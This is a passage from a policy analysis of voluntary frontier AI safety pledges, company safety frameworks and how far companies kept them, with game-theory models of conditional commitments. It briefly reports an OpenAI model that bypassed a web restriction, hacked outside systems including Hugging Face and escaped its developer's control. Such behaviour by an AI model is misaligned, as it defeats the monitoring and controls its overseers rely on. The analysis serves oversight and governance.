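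This was the most demanding promise in any of the four pledges, and the only one that could require a developer to give up a whole product. It was also easy to adjust, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" as the science changed, provided they explained the changes in public. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore raise a threshold instead of breaking the promise.

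Each company also made the promise to stop separately. A company that crossed a threshold did not have to tell its rivals, and they did not have to wait for it. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both comply. The other numbered duties also applied to each company separately: deciding on safeguards, assigning staff and resources, publishing how it had carried out the commitments, and explaining what part outsiders played. The signatories promised to contribute to emerging best practice and "to work toward information sharing". Only these two phrases suggest working with other companies, and neither requires anything definite.

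As in 2023, the commitments applied only to highly capable models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Many of the twenty signatories might never have had such a model, so signing committed them to very little. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that many frontier developers can agree to demanding commitments.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a summer of security failures and public calls for a slowdown. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. President Trump also signed. "Super Intelligence" was the administration's new official term for AI, so the name did not limit the accord to systems far beyond human ability.

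webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the wording of the one-page document, whose formal title was "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
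2. **Internal checks on those controls.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **Outside auditors.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

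The layers are meant to catch each other's failures. If an engineer switches off a monitor to speed up a training run, the internal team should notice. If that team's managers ignore it, the auditor can report the lapse to directors who don't run the project. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer alone would not fix a problem like that, because the warnings already existed, but the third and fourth could help by giving such warnings another route to the board.

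All four layers consist of parallel promises, and the signatories stated explicitly that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord's only duty between companies is to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. These meetings could lead to common procedures, but companies can fulfill the duty by attending, even if they never agree on a standard.

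The third layer also leaves a large gap. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. To judge whether a model was safe enough, an auditor would need a standard for acceptable risk, and the four layers contain none. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points to one possible standard, an auditing framework that the startup AIUC had released the year before with input from several prominent AI companies.

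Deutscher also notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that such guardrails don't always work. The OpenAI model behind the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the web. If the accord mostly describes what companies were already doing, it changed their behaviour little, although it may make stopping more embarrassing.

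### What supporters and critics made of it

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who had challenged the developers to slow down without waiting for Washington, now credited them with "accepting responsibility". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that companies earn trust through safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, speaking at the White House, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended.

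Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start". He had called for slower development that same month, and the four layers don't limit how fast a company may develop AI. That omission matters a good deal in Gan's model.

Basu was less impressed than the signatories and summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Other critics argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. They have a point about enforcement, since a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty under it. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, likewise says it creates no legally binding rules.

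The signatories left open the possibility of legal requirements, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps", and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. On the day of the signing, however, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The clause is therefore weaker than its 2023 counterpart, which came when the host government was openly drafting rules to follow the pledge.

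### How the wording changed

| | White House, 2023–24 | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 9, counting Google and DeepMind as one | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main duties of each company | Test before release, secure weights, label AI content, report publicly | Accept that governments have a role in outside testing | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board oversight |
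| Duties between companies | Share information; join a forum on standards | None | "Work toward information sharing"; contribute to best practice | Meet regularly on standards |
| Deadline | Immediate start, no end date for any task | None | Framework due by the French summit, February 2025 | None |
| Who verifies | Nobody named; outside experts do some of the testing | Government testers, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute | Nobody named; each company explains what part outsiders play, "if at all" | An outside auditor, reporting to a board committee |
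| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None | None; the board committee sees that problems are fixed |

Some of the language became more specific. In 2023 the companies promised to test systems before release, which does not clearly cover an AI agent that escapes during testing. The Seoul text extended assessment to training "as appropriate", and under the 2026 accord companies must monitor models during training, without that qualification. The accord is also the first of the joint texts to mention unintended hacking by a company's own models.

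Commitments on outside scrutiny developed less evenly. In 2023 companies promised that independent experts would do part of the testing. At Seoul companies promised to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in that text, and to explain how outsiders took part, if they did. The accord improved on this by requiring every signatory to have an outside assessor, but it shifted the assessor's focus from the model's dangers to whether the controls worked.

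The most important promise missing from the accord is the promise to stop. Seoul's signatories had to say in advance what would be too dangerous, whereas the accord's signatories only have to fix problems as they find them. The White House signatories committed to public reporting in 2023, and Seoul added exceptions for security and commercial secrets. The accord's four layers require reports to the board but not to the public. A rival would therefore be slow to detect a breach, which makes cooperation harder to sustain in the repeated games. The promise to share information also became narrower. The White House signatories listed subjects to share, including attempts to defeat safeguards. Seoul's signatories left out the list, and the accord's signatories agreed only to meet about standards.

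These omissions don't release anyone from earlier promises. All six of the accord's signatories had also joined the Seoul commitments, and on paper they can be held to both. On that reading, the earlier promise to stop still stands, and the accord adds auditors and board committees to it. But the six companies did not repeat that promise in the accord, at a time when several of their leaders were publicly worried about the pace of development.

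The comparison counts against the idea that a smaller group can agree on more. The accord had the fewest signatories, including all five leading developers, and should have been the most demanding text if a small group were the main advantage. But the strongest promise came from a group of sixteen, most of them well behind the frontier. One case cannot settle the matter, because the hosts also differed, and Basu calls the accord "deliberately light-touch". The larger group may also have agreed to more because most of its members never expected to face the choice.

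### Governments as hosts

A government that convenes developers helps them reach an agreement by setting a date, supplying a draft or at least a venue, and letting each company see the others sign. In a stag hunt, signing publicly can be useful even if the document has no legal force.

Governments have played varying roles in carrying out the pledges. In 2023 the Biden administration consulted twenty other governments while developing the commitments, which it treated as a step towards regulation. The British organisers of Bletchley wanted governments to take part in testing. At Seoul, companies promised to take advice from their home governments on thresholds, as appropriate, and to share with those governments details that the companies could not publish. Trump personally signed the 2026 accord, which gave it more ceremony than its predecessors, but none of its four layers involves a government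 inspector.

A powerful host also makes it harder to tell whether companies signed because their rivals did or because they did not want to refuse a president who can regulate them. The texts would be better evidence of coordination if they took effect only once enough companies had joined. The Paris climate agreement, for example, came into force only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55% of global emissions, had ratified it. None of the four AI pledges has such a condition. The accord's signatories even said they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so their promise does not depend on the law or on what rivals do.

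Another joint text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, appeared in December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted it, about two months after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles concern "human-centred" development and include protection of the environment. The companies again left the drafting to an outsider. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy conferences, drew up the text with government and academic figures, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.

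## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

Several developers have written conditions into their own policies that make their duties depend on what competitors do. None of the four joint pledges included such a condition. The conditions in company policies come in four types.

- Permission to lower safeguards: a company may relax its requirements if a rival is less careful.
- Promise to match higher safeguards: a company must improve if its rivals are more careful.
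- Risk measured against rivals' models: a company judges its model by the danger it adds to what people can already get elsewhere.
- Promise to help a rival: a company stops competing if another developer gets close to the goal first.

| Document | Date | Type of clause | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | 2018 | Promise to help a rival | Still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 |
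| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0 | October 2024 | Permission to lower safeguards | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0 | February 2025 | Permission to lower safeguards | Framework revised in September 2025 and April 2026 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Risk measured against what is available | Current in December 2025 |
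| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Risk measured against what is available | Current in December 2025 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Permission to lower safeguards; risk measured against rivals' models | Rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | February 2026 | Promise to match higher safeguards; risk measured against rivals' models | Version 3.4, July 2026 |

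### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

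In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the second team cuts precautions because it wants to avoid losing. A company that would rather help the winner has less reason to cut them, so the leader can be more careful. OpenAI has promised to help a "value-aligned" rival that is close to success, but the promise has this effect only if the leader believes it, and OpenAI alone decides whether a rival meets those conditions. The promise also doesn't help when two companies are level, which is when the model predicts the least safety.

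The promise's status has been uncertain since OpenAI began to change its corporate structure. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, lists it as lapsing by default under one version of the plan and surviving, with the rest of the Charter, under another. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI's work and did not repeat the promise. He expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This cooperation would be temporary, and the companies would continue to compete. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter.

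### Permission to lower safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. A section called "Marginal risk" deals with a rival that develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area of capability, on four conditions:

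1. It can "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
3. It acknowledges the change in public.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

Most readers saw a shorter version of the clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, began its summary of the clause with "we may adjust our requirements", and critics singled out that line, according to Fortune (2025). The four conditions make the clause much narrower than the line suggests, but they have weaknesses. OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. The fourth requires very little if the rival has almost no safeguards, since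 anything would be more protective. The second becomes easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get worse, because once one model gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a second source adds less risk.

The clause covers Critical models as well as High ones. For Critical models, the framework otherwise requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. A careless rival could therefore lead OpenAI to relax even the strictest rule in the document. The promise to stop that OpenAI had signed earlier at Seoul made no exception for what rivals do.

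Anthropic had earlier given itself similar permission in a note in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its models would add little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

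Google DeepMind's version was the loosest. Its February 2025 framework recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. The company warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same, but it gave no test for deciding when too few had. It has since sharpened its definitions of critical capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025) and, in April 2026, added a further set of capability levels to track.

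### Danger compared with what is already available

The way a company defines danger can also make its commitments depend on rivals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve companies' policies. Meta commits to stop development if its model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If a rival's model already enables that scenario, Meta's arguably no longer does so uniquely, and the commitment to stop may no longer apply. Microsoft rates a model's weapons risk as low if it gives only information "that is already publicly available", and another company could expand what counts as public by giving away a powerful model.

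Some companies use fixed baselines that a rival's release can't change. OpenAI asks how much its model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind defines one of its weapons thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, and a fixed test score doesn't change when rivals release new models either.

OpenAI also considers rivals' models later in its process, when its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough. One factor the group weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The four conditions of the marginal-risk clause do not apply at this step. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders could find it hard to tell how much a rival's carelessness had influenced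 the decision.

Measuring risk this way can miss a large risk that several companies create together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% without AI, 2.8% if either of two models is available, and 3% if both are. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds only 0.2 percentage points, given that the other model is already available. Together the models add 2 points, but the two claims account for only 0.4, and under either company's policy, nobody is responsible for the remaining 1.6.

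### Anthropic's change of February 2026

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before Anthropic rewrote the policy, still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

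Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, for AI that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse the model reliably or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic aims for the stricter standard but "cannot commit" to following it unilaterally.

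Anthropic's stated reason is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reprinted in PC Gamer).

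Anthropic described its earlier policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description slightly overstates the change, because the 2024 note already allowed an exception if a rival's conduct justified one. The stricter standard used to apply by default, but now applies only if Anthropic's position or its rivals' conduct triggers one of three scenarios.

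| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
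| A competitor has a better safeguard | One competitor's safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Below that level, only the last scenario applies. It turns the race to the top into a promise, and it imposes the weakest duty of the scenarios.

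The two scenarios that can force a delay don't cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic then has no lead to give up and no set of careful competitors to match. Race models predict the least safety in roughly this situation. The policy allows Anthropic to pause, as Anthropic (2026) made more explicit in April, but doesn't require it to.

The number of developers matters directly only in the second scenario, because a single careless competitor cancels the duty. The chance that every competitor qualifies therefore falls quickly as their number grows, as does the chance that a pact survives if a single breach ends it. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which scenario it is in.

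Coordination could also make Anthropic's recommendations easier to follow. For highly automated research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist the most capable attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. No such regime exists yet, but companies inside one would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

Anthropic kept some procedural checks on citing competitors to justify its own decisions. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, and what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors,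 must both approve. These rules expose the reasoning to more people, but unlike OpenAI's fourth condition, they set no minimum level of safeguards.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He still gave the company credit for doing so openly, which he thought better than quietly breaking the commitments later or changing the policy just before a release. Companies that copied Anthropic's unconditional promise may also copy its conditional one. GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's first one, and notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks.

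### When "I keep mine if you keep yours" works

Conditions on rivals' behaviour do not have to weaken safety. Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep their safeguards, with these payoffs (the company's own comes first):

| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company drops safeguards | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a pledge, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Dropping safeguards gives a developer a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps them, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival drops them. Both therefore drop them and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept them.

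Now suppose each company pledges to keep its safeguards as long as the other does, and each can immediately see what the other is doing. If one company drops its safeguards, it can no longer earn 4, because the other follows at once and both earn 1. Each earns 3 by keeping its safeguards, so both companies keep them.

Verification takes time in practice. Let f be the share of the race that passes before the rival notices a breach and responds. A company that breaks its commitment while its rival keeps to it earns 4 for that share and 1 for the rest, or 1 + 3f in all. This is less than 3 as long as f is below two thirds, so in a race that lasts a year, the rival has to notice the breach and respond within eight months.

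Slow detection also makes it riskier to pledge in the first place, since a faithful company facing a cheat earns nothing until it finds out. If p is the probability that the rival is faithful, pledging beats cheating when

3p + (1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 + 3f) + (1 − p)

which simplifies to p > f / (2(1 − f)). If a breach takes three months of the year to detect, a company needs to be only 17% confident in its rival. At six months it needs 50%, and at eight months no amount of confidence is enough. Good verification can therefore make up for a lack of trust, and developers that distrust each other have the most to gain from it.

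A mistake can end this cooperation even if neither company cheats. Suppose both are keeping their safeguards, but the first misreads a leaked document and concludes that the second has dropped its own. The first then drops its safeguards, as it pledged to do. The second sees this real breach and does the same. Each company now has accurate evidence that the other is racing and believes it kept its own word, but their payoffs have fallen from 3 each to 1 each.

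Having few developers helps more with avoiding false alarms than it does in most arguments for coordination. Each developer has to watch every other, so a false alarm can arise in two ways between two developers and in twenty ways among five. If each has a 1% probability per quarter and they are independent, a pact between two developers has a 92% chance of getting through a year without a false alarm, and a pact among five has a 45% chance. Even a group of five, which is small by the standards of most industries, would need a way to survive false alarms.

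OpenAI's conditions could limit the damage. Rigorous confirmation makes a false alarm less likely, and a public announcement gives the wrongly accused rival a chance to correct it. The rule about staying more protective than the rival also keeps repeated cuts from removing safeguards entirely. For example, two companies might both have OpenAI's clause and safeguards at strength 10. The first wrongly believes the second has fallen to 4, and lowers its own to 5. The second correctly observes this and may lower its safeguards to just above 5. The cuts then stop, because the second company has to stay above the first, and the first no longer has a rival with weaker safeguards than its own. The error has still reduced both companies' protection by about half.

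No two developers have exchanged pledges like those in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own conditions and can change them without the other's agreement. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's safety practices are worse, while Anthropic's second and third scenarios apply when rivals' practices are better or at least good. OpenAI's framework does not require it to improve when Anthropic does. OpenAI also says only that it "could" lower its requirements, which is a weaker deterrent than a promise to do so.

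### Should one careless developer release the others?

Supporters of these clauses argue that a company acting alone gives up a lot for little protection. How much protection it provides depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can try every model on the market and use the least guarded one, so strict safeguards at four companies out of five may achieve little more than none. The danger of an AI escaping its developer's control arises separately at each company, so a company that controls its own models removes one source of that danger whatever the others do.

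The breach of Hugging Face was a danger of this second kind. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. A rival with no monitoring would not have made the model's escape less harmful. Yet OpenAI's marginal-risk clause covers cybersecurity and self-improving AI as well as biological weapons. The clause's second condition should prevent a reduction where OpenAI's own models are the danger, if OpenAI applies it strictly.

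The defence may also overstate what a company loses by keeping its safeguards alone. In the worked example, that company gets a payoff of 0, compared with 1 for joining the race. If the payoff for keeping its safeguards alone were 2, the company should keep them even after its rival dropped its own, and it would not need permission to lower them. OpenAI made the new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs without waiting for competitors to do the same, so it evidently judged a 20% overhead bearable. Halting development for a year would be a much greater loss, and the original payoffs look more realistic in that case.

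Critics argue that if every developer has such a clause, one defector releases them all from their commitments. Each developer that joins the field also makes a defection more likely. Announcing the clause in advance deters a rival that values joint restraint, since it would lose if the others dropped their commitments in response, but not one that expects to do best when no one is restrained, such as a company trying to catch up. If such a company defects, the clause leads to the outcome Anthropic said it feared, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

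Permission to relax a safeguard is easiest to defend when a rival's model has made that safeguard pointless. The case for relaxing safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, or those that secure its weights, is weak. None of the clauses explicitly makes this distinction.

### Whether any developer has used a clause

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly invoked a permission to lower its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its marginal-risk clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger safeguards after the Hugging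 Face breach and early signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September and required stronger safeguards, still citing the framework of April 2025.

The Charter's promise is harder to assess because OpenAI never said how it would announce that a rival had come close enough to trigger it. OpenAI has not publicly stopped competing with anyone. Anthropic also did not invoke its clauses when it delayed its next training run in November 2026, since Amodei did not tie the delay to a lead over competitors or to their safeguards.

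A developer can also avoid the conditions by changing the policy. Anthropic replaced its whole policy instead of using its 2024 note to lower a particular safeguard. It cited what competitors might do, although by its own account no careless rival had yet forced the choice. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 and could keep, tighten or drop the marginal-risk clause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for their legal obligations. Either company can therefore loosen a voluntary promise in response to a rival without breaking the law.

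## How far developers kept their joint promises

Nobody was appointed to check whether companies kept the joint pledges of 2023 and 2024, so academics and campaign groups did this themselves, relying mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. The average company met 53% of them. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

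One indicator comes from the promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point for sharing with other companies only if it shared something it had not made public. They collected blog posts, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them separately scored each company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

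Nine of the sixteen companies got the point for sharing information. Adobe belongs to C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where images come from, but did not get the point because the researchers knew of no confidential information passing between members. Meta argued that it had kept the commitment by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting instead, but gave Meta the point on other evidence.

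The preprint of the paper, in which the overall average was 52%, has a full table of scores. Averaging them by signing date gives these results:

| Commitment | All 16 companies | 7 that signed in July 2023 | 8 that signed in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information | 50% | 75% | 31% |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 38% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
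| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 75% | 61% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| AI for society's problems | 35% | 43% | 33% |

The 92% average for marking content is misleading because several companies that make no audio or image models, and so had nothing to mark, received full scores. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Excluding this commitment lowers the preprint's overall average from 52% to 46%.

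All eight September signatories scored zero on securing model weights, as did Apple, Inflection and Meta. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Some of the zeros are weak evidence about safety, because the White House asked the same things of every signatory, including companies that mostly don't develop models.

### What the scores can and cannot show

The scores measure disclosure, which can differ a lot from conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, while one that describes mediocre precautions in a blog post may score a point. Scoring companies from public documents would produce much the same gap between public reporting (64%) and weight security (17%) even if they kept both promises equally well. The gap is therefore weak evidence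 for race models, which predict that developers keep promises that rivals can easily check and neglect the others.

The pledge's wording also left a lot to judgement, and the two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Some scores are probably too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct conflicted with it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

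The larger problem is that the study has no baseline from before the pledge. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without signing.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's six members were large or leading AI developers, with the staff to write long safety documents and many outsiders demanding them. This is a more likely reason for the gap than the members' regular contact with each other, and they might have scored just as well without the Forum. Membership itself helped companies score on sharing information, but at most two indicators depend on it, worth about 7 of the 33 percentage points between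 the groups.

The study contains one clear case of companies voluntarily giving an outsider access. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Each agreement was between one company and the government, so neither company depended on the other.

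### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is much easier to check. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI). The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were not on the list. Of the four companies that joined later, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks, and MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

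All five leading developers produced a framework, compared with seven of the other fifteen signatories. This is some evidence in favour of small groups, but only Meta and xAI, among the five, can have started publishing because of the pledge. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind announced its own a few days before the Seoul summit.

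The pledge probably affected the timing. Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first frameworks in the ten days before the deadline, and Google DeepMind revised its own that month. There is no obvious other reason for so many companies to finish at once. The shared deadline apparently led several of them to write down rules they might otherwise have put off, though that doesn't show that any of them would have refused to write rules if the others had refused.

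Some companies published frameworks that fell short of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul signatories, reported nine days after the deadline that most had not kept the promise in full. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta had published a framework by then, but promised to secure its dangerous models against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That wording allows almost any level of security if better security would be expensive.

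xAI's case is the clearest. On the day of the deadline it published a document marked as a draft, which applied only to unspecified future models that were not yet in development. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date in May, and published the final version on 20 August 2025. For six months after the deadline, then, xAI had a safety framework that covered none of the models it was selling.

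### Models released before their safety reports

The developers that signed the White House pledge promised to publish a report on every significant new model it covered. In 2025, three leading developers released models without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It described the release as experimental and said a card would follow once the model was generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, and outside researchers complained that it contained very little about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google added more detail at the end of that month.

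In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt frontier development, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It also told Time that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it in March.

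Google could defend itself on the wording of the pledges. In Seoul, companies pledged to be open about how they carry out their frameworks, but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The 2023 promise to the White House fits the complaint better, but it has no deadline either, and Google did eventually publish a report. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence, since people could use and misuse it in the same way whatever Google called it. The argument went on for months because neither pledge defined what counted as a release.

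OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card, because the model was not at the frontier. The scope of the White House pledge gives this reasoning some support. According to Wang and colleagues, the pledge originally compared new models with GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed it to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than some of OpenAI's earlier models but weaker at reasoning than its most advanced ones, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the later wording did not cover it. A company that reports only on its strongest model can leave out products that far more people use.

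xAI had no such argument when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, since it presented the model as the most intelligent in the world. The model card arrived six weeks later, on the same day as the final framework. xAI had not signed the White House pledge, so the relevant promise was the one it had made at Seoul. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public within days of the launch. Competitors' employees had noticed a lapse almost at once and objected to it, which is the first half of what enforcement requires in the repeated games. The second half, some cost to the offender, did not follow. xAI lost some reputation among people who follow AI safety, and no rival is known to have withdrawn any cooperation because of it.

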